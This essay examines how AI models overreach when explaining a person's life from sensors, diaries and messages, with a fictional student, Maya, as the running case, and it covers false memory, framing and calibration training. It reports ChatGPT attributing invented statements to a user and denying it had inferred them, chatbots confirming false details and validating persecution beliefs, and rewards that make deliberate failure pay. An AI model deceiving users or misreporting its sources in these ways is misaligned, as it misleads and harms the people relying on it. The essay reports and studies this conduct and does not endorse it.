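More data can also give a model more things to blame. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes an engineer in India who gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. His question assumed that a colleague was responsible, and Claude named one as a "prime suspect". Android Authority's *Which coworker stresses you out most?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same project, which ranked co-workers by heart-rate spikes during meetings. Claude could name someone only because the calendar showed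 who attended the meetings where the engineer's heart rate rose, but those might also have been the meetings where he had to present.

Extra data helps when the rival explanations predict different things about it. For example, they make different predictions about how Maya slept while her aunt was caring for her father.

### Weaknesses of the study

All three models are small, so their scores may not apply to the assistants people use in late 2026. The researchers were testing whether overreach occurs across different models, not ranking them.

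The scores also depend on a single judge, Claude. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 100 explanations, but they compared their answers with each other's, not Claude's. They agreed on whether an explanation overreached at all in 75% of cases. They agreed on 86% of individual questions, but most answers were no, so some agreement would be expected by chance. Two people who each answered yes to a random 15% of questions would agree about 75% of the time.

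The two researchers' scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, more than the average effect of the bounded prompt (0.05 to 0.07). Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias in the judge would not. The file Claude scored also showed which prompt had produced each explanation, which may have biased its scores in favor of the bounded prompt.

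Another problem is that the days treated as unusual were fairly common. If a student's sleep follows a bell curve, it will be at least one standard deviation below average on about one day in six. If activity, sleep and mood varied independently, at least one of them would be that low on about 40% of days. Yet the prompts told models that the measure had deviated substantially from the student's baseline. For many of these days, the best explanation may have been ordinary variation with no special cause.

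The data for at least one day were probably wrong. GLOBEM listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a day that the researchers had classed as a poor night. GPT-5-nano called the value unusual for the student and suggested causes, and Claude answered yes to six questions. A model should check whether a reading is possible before explaining it.

The score measures whether the data supported an explanation, not whether the explanation was true. The models blamed some students' bad days on stress, and some of those students probably were stressed. The datasets rarely include the real cause, so we can't tell from the study how often the models guessed correctly.

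### What changes with diaries and emails

Sensor data almost never contain reasons, but diaries and emails often do. Suppose Maya wrote one morning in January that she had lain awake worrying about her father. A model explaining that night could then quote her instead of guessing that she was worried. But the entry wouldn't explain the whole month, or prove that worry was what kept her awake that night.

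Models may also guess what people felt from written records. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, using private Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents. Ten models with downloadable weights read a month of each person's messages and predicted that person's questionnaire answers. This tests inferences about experience more than explanations of events, but some questions were causal, such as whether social media had interfered with sleep.

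The models did best on things that happen in the messages. With the better of two search methods, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.38 for how often people discussed mental health and 0.31 for discrimination. It was 0.05 for whether social media disturbed their sleep and −0.22 for social support, so people with higher predicted support tended to report slightly less of it.

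In one case, a model found messages in which friends offered comfort and practical help, and it predicted a support score of 3.8. The participant's own score was 0. The messages did not show that the participant felt supported, and people may receive more comforting messages because they are struggling.

Models also took a lack of evidence to mean that a cause was absent. One looked for signs that social media caused a participant anxiety or made them avoid other activities, found no direct evidence, and predicted a score of 0, but the participant had scored 3.33. A model that avoids guessing should leave the question open instead of ruling the cause out. Sometimes models noted their uncertainty but still gave an unsupported score, much as Llama did with the student who slept for almost 14 hours.

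Ding and colleagues also found that using everyday phrases to search for messages, instead of the questionnaire's wording, improved most predictions but made predictions of social support less accurate. Finding more relevant messages didn't help when those messages couldn't answer the question.

### Newer and larger models

More capable models still go beyond their evidence, although the tests so far differ from the sensor study. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks. Another model judged whether each claim about the person restated the facts, followed from them by one reasonable step, relied on a stereotype or had no basis. On a sample of 400 claims, that model and a human annotator agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

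The share of claims that relied on stereotypes or had no basis ranged from about 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to 49% for the small Qwen3-8B. Larger models weren't always better. GPT-5.5 made such claims slightly more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano (38.5% against 37.6%). Some tasks encouraged invention, such as describing a home that the person had never mentioned. In the task closest to explaining a life, identifying what stressed the person most, 40% of claims were stereotyped or baseless.

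The same models were much more careful when asked to list what they could infer and cite evidence for each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. The comparison isn't exact, because an inference can be unsupported without being incorrect, but it suggests that the task affects how far a model goes beyond the evidence. For Maya, it may be safer to have a model list its inferences and their evidence before it writes any explanation.

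Unsupported inferences can also build up in an assistant's memory. In a small trial with two invented people, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred details about each person after eight rounds of conversation. It noted that one had an "urban professional lifestyle" after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The trial's instructions to retain earlier details encouraged this buildup. A later explanation that used such notes as evidence could seem much better supported than it was.

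Models might make fewer mistakes with a full archive than with only three facts. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ten people's complete conversations with an AI companion, a total of 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each described how every person thinks, feels and makes decisions. The researchers compared these descriptions with reference descriptions whose entries cite the messages they are based on.

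The models recovered 86% to 89% of the reference entries, but only 56% to 59% of the entries they wrote matched the reference. Some of the unmatched entries may be correct, because other models drafted the reference descriptions before people reviewed them. The three models agreed with each other more than with the reference, which could mean that they made the same unsupported inferences or that they noticed the same real traits the reference left out.

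The same study also tested models on messages that needed nothing from earlier conversations. Models never mentioned earlier conversations when they had no access to them. When the researchers supplied ten earlier messages chosen without regard to relevance, the models used them in 61% of replies. A model explaining Maya's resignation may likewise include an old entry just because it is in the record, even if the entry has nothing to do with why she left.

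Newer models can also misread the data before they try to explain it. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on ten-option questions about real records from wearable devices, covering up to 500 days. The best model answered 73% correctly, and most scored below 60%. The small models in the sensor study usually described the unusual day correctly, but they had only three days of data.

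### When the source is invented too

An unsupported cause is harder to detect if the model also claims the user supplied it. When one ChatGPT user asked how their likes and dislikes had formed, ChatGPT promised to use only what the user had explicitly shared. It then said the user had expressed frustration with colleagues who argued strategy well but shut down when the work became emotional.

The user disagreed and asked what they had written to support this. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't inferred anything and that the user had described this many times. It did not acknowledge that the user had never said so until they pressed for a specific example. ChatGPT had some true facts about the user's work and travels because they had chat memory turned on. Those facts probably made the invented ones more convincing.

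This is one person's account and doesn't show how often such inventions occur. The user could challenge the claim because it concerned recent conversations and felt wrong. Maya would find it much harder to be sure she had never written a particular sentence in ten years of diaries. A model should therefore give the exact words and date for anything it says she wrote, and ordinary search software should confirm that the passage exists. That would catch an invented quotation, but not a real one that doesn't support the cause the model names.

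## Telling the person: wording, suggestion and harm

Once a model has weighed the rival explanations, it has to tell Maya, the fictional doctoral student, what it found. It might show her the leading explanation and ask whether it sounds right, since she lived through the events and knows things that the archive leaves out. But people often agree with vague or flattering explanations, and hearing an explanation can change what they later believe about their own past.

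### Why agreement is weak evidence

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about such things as hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received the same typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Most of its 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

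The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) gives the average as 4.3. The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Sixteen rated the sketch as perfect, but only two in the whole group accepted all 13 statements. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

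Many of the statements probably were true of the students, but the students were wrong to think the questionnaire had revealed something personal, because the same words would fit almost anyone. If a model tells Maya that she felt torn between her own needs and other people's expectations, she may rightly agree, but so would many people who finish their doctorates.

Her agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Suppose 95% of people would agree with a correct explanation and 87% with a generic one, as in Forer's class. Agreement then favours the correct explanation by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Disagreement is more informative, because it cuts the odds that the explanation is correct to about 40% of what they were.

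However, people also reject explanations because they dislike them. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game, then showed them predictions about how they would invest in future. Lee had invented the predictions but attributed them to AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the people received favourable predictions, and they rated them as more valid, reliable, useful and personal than the other half rated their unfavourable ones. A more reflective thinking style made no significant difference to how much people believed the predictions. If Maya accepts that she had too much to cope with but rejects the idea that she had lost interest, it may only be because the first explanation is easier to hear.

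Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of single statements, so the model will learn more by asking Maya whether her short nights began before her father fell ill than by asking whether the whole explanation feels right. It should also record her answers when she gives them, because she may misremember them later. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick, 32 students tried to recall their ratings of the sketch. Half of the 16 who had rated it perfect remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem.

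### Memories that come from suggestion

An explanation can also create false memories. If a model tells Maya that her supervisor probably hinted at leaving during the spring, she may try to picture the conversation and later mistake what she imagined for a memory.

Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested a stronger version of this in 1995. They gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events, all supposedly from a relative. One, about being lost in a shopping mall at around age five, was false. After two interviews, the researchers judged that about 25% of participants remembered it fully or partly.

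Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the "lost in the mall" study with 123 people in 2023. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) shows how much the result depends on who decides what counts as a memory. Trained coders found a false memory in 35% of participants, but only 8% had a full memory and the rest had partial ones. When asked directly, 14% of participants said they remembered the event.

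In *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin (2025) report that they read the 43 transcripts the coders had counted as false memories. They accepted only five, or 4% of all participants. Nobody had recalled all six main elements of the invented story. About half of the 43 described really being lost, or something similar, and clearly distinguished it from the suggested event.

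Drouin and colleagues also report the replies. Loftus and others pointed out that true memories also contain wrong or missing details, so a false memory needn't match the suggestion closely. Murphy and a colleague objected that one of the six elements was the child's age, which nobody with a full false memory had mentioned. Counting elements also gave the mall's name as much weight as being lost.

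The true rate of complete false memories is therefore probably below 35%. But Maya could misunderstand her life without forming one. In the 2023 study, another 52% of participants believed they had been lost even though they couldn't remember it. A few may really have been lost, since relatives forget things, but most had only been told so by a source they trusted. Maya could similarly come to believe she had a conversation with her supervisor that she doesn't remember.

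Ordinary events may be the easiest to suggest. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports a study in which highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when researchers suggested that the event had happened once. A single remark in a corridor is an event of this kind, and the person's archive would contain nothing to prove the model wrong about it.

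Drouin and colleagues report that telling participants about the deception worked for the vast majority of them in the 2023 study, though three still believed they had been lost. *Unringing the bell* describes a related method, in which researchers remind people that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's description. A model that discovers it has given Maya a false detail should explicitly withdraw the detail and tell her where it came from, because silently correcting the summary would leave her belief in place.

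### False memories from chatbots

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could have the same effect. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. Three of the groups answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One was about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

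One group answered these questions in a written survey, a second with a chatbot that followed a script, and a third with a chatbot that generated its own replies. A fourth group was not asked them. The researchers had instructed the third group's chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When a participant confirmed that there was a camera, it told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised their attention to detail. All four groups then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

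| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the agreement and praise probably mattered more than the chat format. After a week, the gap between the top and bottom rows had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because people who had seen no misleading questions made more errors than before. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot remained more confident in their false memories.

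Because the chatbot in this experiment was instructed to confirm mistakes, the results don't show how often ordinary assistants do so. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes a somewhat less artificial study, in which 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Discussing the article with a misleading chatbot produced significantly more false recollections than reading a misleading summary. But the study tested memory immediately and used material with no particular personal relevance to the participants, as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes.

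Neither experiment involved people's memories of their own lives. Those memories might be harder to change because people know their lives well, but a personal archive gives a model better material for suggestion. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies with 423 people, in which about 30% formed false memories. The figure rose to 46% when the suggestion included details about the person and researchers asked them to imagine the event, without showing a photograph. An assistant reading Maya's diary has many such details, so it should never ask her to imagine a scene that the archive doesn't contain.

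It shouldn't illustrate one either. The MIT Media Lab summarises an experiment in which people viewed photographs and later saw altered versions. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images roughly doubled false recollections compared with the original photographs. The year-end picture that ChatGPT made for Blashki showed only objects, such as a stethoscope and a mug of peppermint tea. A realistic picture of Maya arguing with her supervisor would be much riskier.

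### A satisfying story and a true one

In *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982), the psychoanalyst Donald Spence distinguished two kinds of truth in accounts of someone's past. An account has historical truth if it matches what happened, and narrative truth if it connects the pieces into a coherent story that feels complete and convincing. Spence argued that therapists often cannot establish the historical truth, and that their interpretations may help because of their narrative truth. According to No Subject's *Donald Spence*, his emphasis on narrative truth influenced later narrative approaches to psychoanalysis.

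The philosopher David Jopling is more sceptical about what such help shows. *Much ado to know myself* argues that some of the insights people gain in therapy are placebos. A false insight might make a person feel better by giving them a sense of finally understanding, much as a sugar pill can help a patient without containing a drug. Jopling's book, *Talking Cures and Placebo Effects*, defends the same hypothesis, but only for some of the changes that therapy produces. Even this limited hypothesis implies that a false explanation of Maya's resignation could bring her relief.

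Even if an explanation comforts Maya, its accuracy matters because people use explanations to make decisions. If she believes she left her doctorate only because her father was ill, she might start another when he recovers. If the work itself had exhausted her, the same thing could happen again. A story that only has to satisfy its listener also doesn't explain the event it describes.

Maya may still want a way of thinking about that year that she can live with. A model can offer one, as long as it doesn't claim to be explaining what caused her to resign.

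### Whether people need a life story

The psychologist Dan McAdams gives the main argument for coherent stories. In Hoque's summary in *Don't Let AI Write the Story of Your Life*, people understand who they are by joining the past they remember and the future they imagine into an evolving story that gives life some unity and purpose. McAdams and colleagues reported in 2001 that adults whose stories moved from bad events to good outcomes tended to report greater well-being. A 2016 review by Jonathan Adler and colleagues found that features of people's stories often predicted well-being even after researchers accounted for other characteristics, such as personality traits.

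Most of this evidence is correlational. Happier people may find it easier to tell hopeful stories, and a secure job could improve both the story and the mood. A 2012 study by Adler is more informative because it collected written accounts from 47 adults as they went through psychotherapy. Their stories showed a growing sense of control over their lives, which tended to increase before their mental health improved. The stories also became more coherent, but that wasn't related to the improvement. Therapy may have caused both the sense of control and the recovery, so even this study can't show that changing a story makes people well.

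These studies also examined stories that people told about themselves, and didn't test what happens when a model supplies one. Hoque argues that struggling to find the right words is part of how people work out who they are, and recommends writing a messy draft before using AI. Blashki similarly complains that the ChatGPT review provided ready-made insights without any of the usual work. Both are opinion pieces, but having Maya write her own account first is also a good idea because it preserves a version that the model's suggestions have not influenced.

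In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson denied both that all people experience their lives as narratives and that they need to do so to live well. Some people, including Strawson, don't feel that their present self existed in the distant past, though they know that the same human being did. He also argued that people tend to alter their past when they retell it, and that retelling can lead them away from self-understanding. His argument relies on introspection and literary examples, so it doesn't show how common people like him are. It is still a good reason not to present Maya's resignation as the latest chapter in a lifelong struggle, when she may want only a few causes and their dates.

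*Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* argues that gross factual errors can disqualify a person's story, but that the same facts allow several acceptable ones. It also argues that people try to act out the futures their stories suggest. If a model tells Maya that she gives up whenever she loses support, she might avoid difficult work and so seem to prove it right. Lee proposed an experiment to test whether AI predictions fulfil themselves in this way but had not yet run it.

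In a small 2003 study of cognitive therapy for psychosis, Paul Chadwick and colleagues found that some clients felt their formulation helped them understand their problems, while others found it saddening, upsetting or worrying. Therapists thought that sharing the formulation had improved their relationship with the client, but the clients' own ratings of the relationship showed no clear change. Someone who offers a neat explanation may therefore misjudge how the other person has received it. A model has even less evidence of Maya's reaction, because it can't see her face.

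### When assistants distort how people see their lives

Long conversations with an assistant can reinforce a false account. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes a proposed feedback loop in which a user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced and returns with a more elaborate version. It also presents the main objection, that the user's beliefs might have developed the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Earlier evidence had not settled the question. Directly contradicting a delusion often fails to correct it.

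Most people who ask about their past are not delusional, but an assistant can still distort their beliefs in milder ways. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these were more common in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them, or passed firm moral judgements on people who weren't there.

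The study measured the potential for harm in the text and could not show how users' beliefs had changed. But users rated conversations with greater potential for harm more favourably than others, which is the problem from Forer's class on a larger scale. A company that judged explanations by their approval ratings could end up rewarding the most misleading ones.

### How to put an explanation to someone

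Therapists have rules for offering a client an explanation. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists to define ten things therapists do in conversation, such as asking questions, reflecting back what a client has said, and interpreting. An interpretation is the therapist's own hypothesis about a meaning, function, cause or pattern, so any explanation of Maya's resignation counts as one.

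Under their rule, a therapist should offer an interpretation only with enough context to support a plausible hypothesis. The therapist should present it tentatively, base it on what the client has shared, and make clear what it connects or explains. Therapists should also invite "correction, elaboration, or non-fit explicitly." They should avoid diagnostic language, excessive certainty and interpretations more complex than the material supports.

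An interpretation phrased as a question is still an interpretation. Asking Maya "Could it be that you had already decided by June?" puts the idea in her mind as surely as stating it would. It is also easier to state the rule that interpretations should be offered as possibilities than to follow it. In one of Baldo and colleagues' examples, a client is told that a conflict between wanting closeness and expecting hurt "keeps you stuck", with no sign that this is only a possibility.

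Baldo and colleagues used these definitions to compare models with human therapists, not to test whether following the rule helps clients. They found that the setting affected how often models interpreted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely offered an interpretation when writing the next reply in real therapy sessions, but it interpreted more often than human therapists when it led simulated sessions from the start. Five psychologists agreed only moderately on which remarks were interpretations, so small differences may not mean much.

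Someone reading an explanation of their own life needs a few safeguards beyond the rule. The model should first ask Maya what she wants to know and in how much detail. She may want to know why she left in March, or whether she is likely to leave her next job, and she may not want to revisit her father's illness. Before showing her anything, the model should then ask what she remembers, using open questions such as "What do you remember about that June?" rather than "Were you exhausted in June?"

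The model should present its observations next, with dates and exact words, so that Maya can correct the record before reading any conclusions. It can then offer at least two explanations that fit these facts, including her own if she has one. It should give each about the same care and detail, since Maya could be swayed by the more vivid account. It should state how confident it is in the explanation it prefers and what evidence would lead it to prefer another. It should finish by asking her what is wrong or missing.

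### Numbers or words for uncertainty

People interpret words for probability very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Their colleague Sherman Kent later asked them what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Climate reports use "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues found that readers tended to assume much lower figures, even with a key to the terms. Putting the numbers next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

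Numbers can also mislead by suggesting that somebody measured something. The earlier figure of 61.6% for exhaustion, for example, looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. A model should use both words and a rough range, briefly explain what the range refers to, and name the assumption that matters most. If it can't defend even a rough range, it should tell her, without a number, which explanation it prefers and why.

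Each claim should also come with its own statement of confidence. The date of the supervisor's email may be almost certain while its effect on Maya is not, and a general warning at the end that AI can make mistakes would not help her tell which claim is less certain.

### Abuse, diagnosis and absent people

Suggestion is most dangerous when the subject is abuse. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes how some therapists tried to recover supposedly repressed memories with hypnosis, guided imagery and repeated sessions, sometimes over years. Experimental psychologists regard these techniques as highly suggestive. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* likewise attributes false recovered memories mainly to suggestion by other people. A model should therefore never infer forgotten abuse from low mood, missing diary pages or dislike of a relative, and never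 ask a user to search their memory for it.

Treating a person's report of abuse as a probable false memory would be just as wrong. Andrews and Brewin warn against dismissing testimony merely because memory is imperfect, and many people who report abuse have always remembered it. If a user describes abuse, the model should keep to the user's own words, add no details and avoid pressing for more. Completing the explanation matters less than whether the user is safe now and whether they want help from someone qualified.

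A model should be similarly careful about diagnosis. Maya's short nights and missed meetings could be signs of depression, but early trains and a sick father could also explain them. The model can point out the short nights and suggest seeing a doctor if they continue. It shouldn't tell her that she was depressed unless it is reporting what a clinician wrote at the time.

People outside the conversation cannot correct what a model writes about them. Maya's archive shows that her supervisor announced plans to leave in November, but not that the supervisor had stopped caring about Maya's work. If Maya asks why the supervisor decided to leave, the model should include possibilities that have nothing to do with her, such as a better job or a family move. A confident answer based only on Maya's emails could lead her to end the relationship.

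### Maya's explanation, written badly and well

Here is an invented answer that breaks most of these rules:

> You left because you were burnt out. Deep down, you had already made your decision by June, but you have always put other people's needs before your own. When your supervisor lost faith in you and began planning an exit, you felt abandoned. Your father's illness finally gave you permission to go. You may also have been suffering from depression. Leaving wasn't a failure. It was the bravest thing you could have done.

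Maya might well find this answer moving, but its remark about other people's needs could have come from Forer's sketch. The praise makes the rest easier to accept. The answer adds a motive for the supervisor, a feeling of abandonment and a moment of permission, none of which is in the archive. The word "may" does little to soften the diagnosis. The answer gives Maya no dates to check and no other explanations to consider, so she can only decide whether she likes it.

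In the better version, the model has already asked Maya what she remembers about June. She said it was a bad month, but she isn't sure why.

> You asked why you left in March instead of finishing. On 14 June, you wrote, "I want to leave." Your father fell ill in September, and from October you missed about half of your lab meetings and travelled home most weekends. Your supervisor announced plans to leave in November. In January, your tracker recorded less than six hours of sleep on most nights. More than one explanation fits these facts. You may have been exhausted before the summer, and would probably have left even if your supervisor had stayed. Or June may have been a low point, like the one in your second year, and you could have finished if you hadn't lost your supervisor. It may also have taken both. You said last year that you left because your father was ill. His illness came after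 June, but it may have been what made the winter too hard. Earlier exhaustion seems slightly more likely to have been the main cause, but the evidence is weak. I put the chance at roughly 35% to 60%, depending on how much weight the June entries deserve. If you often wrote like that and then felt better, your supervisor's departure becomes the stronger explanation. Which of these facts are wrong, and what is missing? Messages or notes from that spring would help most, especially any that show when you first heard that your supervisor might leave.

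This version is less comforting, and Maya may be frustrated to get several possibilities instead of an answer. If she wants something shorter, the model can cut the list of facts and keep the uncertainty.

Suppose she replies, "Yes, it was exhaustion. That's exactly it." The model should add her reply to the timeline as something she reported after reading the explanation, and leave its estimate almost unchanged. If she replies instead that a labmate told her in May about the supervisor's plans, the model can check that claim. If a message from that month confirms it, the model will have to weigh the explanations again.

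## Training models to state the right confidence

The better of the two answers to Maya, the fictional doctoral student, put the chance that earlier exhaustion was the main cause at roughly 35% to 60%. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that about 60 of every 100 claims it makes at 60% confidence are true. Checking this requires a long series of estimates, because nobody can check one on its own. Developers can train a model to be well calibrated if they know which of its claims were true, but they usually don't know what caused the events in a person's life.

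### The Brier score

The Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened. For each claim, we take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average over all claims, and lower is better.

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 claims are true, and it states the same confidence every time.

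| Stated confidence | Penalty for each true claim | Penalty for each false claim | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a claim has probability p of being true and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so the model gets its best average score by stating its honest estimate. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

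Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, instead of its square, a claim with a 60% chance of being true would receive an average penalty of 0.48 at a stated 60%, but only 0.40 at 100%. Training on that rule would teach a model to state 100% confidence in anything more likely than not.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. If 60 of 100 claims are true, a model that states 60% for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. Suppose another model states 90% for 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.15, which is better than the first model's 0.24. A model could also be well calibrated without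 reading any diaries, by stating the same base rate for every student whose supervisor leaves.

Researchers therefore often report two further measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of claims with similar stated confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

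### Adding the score to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This scoring doesn't penalize wild guesses or reward the model for admitting doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), works as follows:

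1. The model receives a question whose answer the developers know.
2. It reasons, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. Software checks the answer and sets c to 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The reward is c − (q − c)².

A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

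The first c in the formula rewards the model for giving its best answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Without the first c, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p). An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated at 60% confidence, would then earn −0.24 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

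Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this happens in practice. When they trained a small model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. They also tried keeping the point for correctness but doubling the Brier penalty, so that failing deliberately scores higher than trying whenever p is below 50%. On one set, this gave an accuracy of 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. With the RLCR formula, accuracy stayed close to its usual level.

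Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete information, as it would with a personal archive.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
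| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still 0.21, and the probabilities the model gave to contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 100%. Questions about Maya's life would be unfamiliar to a model trained on trivia, and the probabilities it gave to rival explanations could also add up to more than 100%.

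According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models tend to state only a few confidence values, which limits what they can learn from calibration training, because training can't reward a value that the model never states. Fine-tuning the model on a balanced range of values before this training improved the results of five training methods. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model gave low confidence for most of the answers it still got wrong.

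### Training the wording of long answers

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express its confidence in individual claims throughout a paragraph.

The researchers first had the model write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model combined these into one summary, stating each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the summary would state that name with about 90% confidence. They then fine-tuned the original model on such summaries.

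In the next stage, the model wrote a new paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, which is −0.22 for 80% and −2.30 for 10%. The model therefore learned from what a reader would conclude, which is useful because people interpret words such as "likely" very differently.

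The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The same was true with human readers instead of simulated ones. The confidence the model expressed was also useful when it wrote biographies, which it had not been trained to do.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and rewarded scores that matched a fact-checker's. On one test, the Brier score was 0.06, compared with 0.145 for an earlier method that generates several answers and compares them. They studied only factual claims, so their work doesn't cover the causal claims in an explanation of Maya's resignation.

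Another approach matches the wording to the model's own uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates this uncertainty by sampling the model's answer repeatedly, then trains the model to add a matching phrase, such as "it is unlikely". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) chooses phrases using people's ratings of how confident each one sounds. The wording can still mislead, because the model can be consistently wrong. If a bias from training makes it blame exhaustion in every sample, it will learn to sound certain about exhaustion.

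### How well current models judge themselves

On short questions, some models judge their own answers about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and measured their confidence with Brier scores, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing and always stating 25% confidence.

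Fifty of the questions had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models generally recognised that they were guessing and stated about 25% confidence. This is encouraging, but the chance of guessing correctly is easy to work out when a question lists four options. It is harder to work out for a question like why Maya left, because nobody can list every possible reason.

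Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried, as it often is in an archive.

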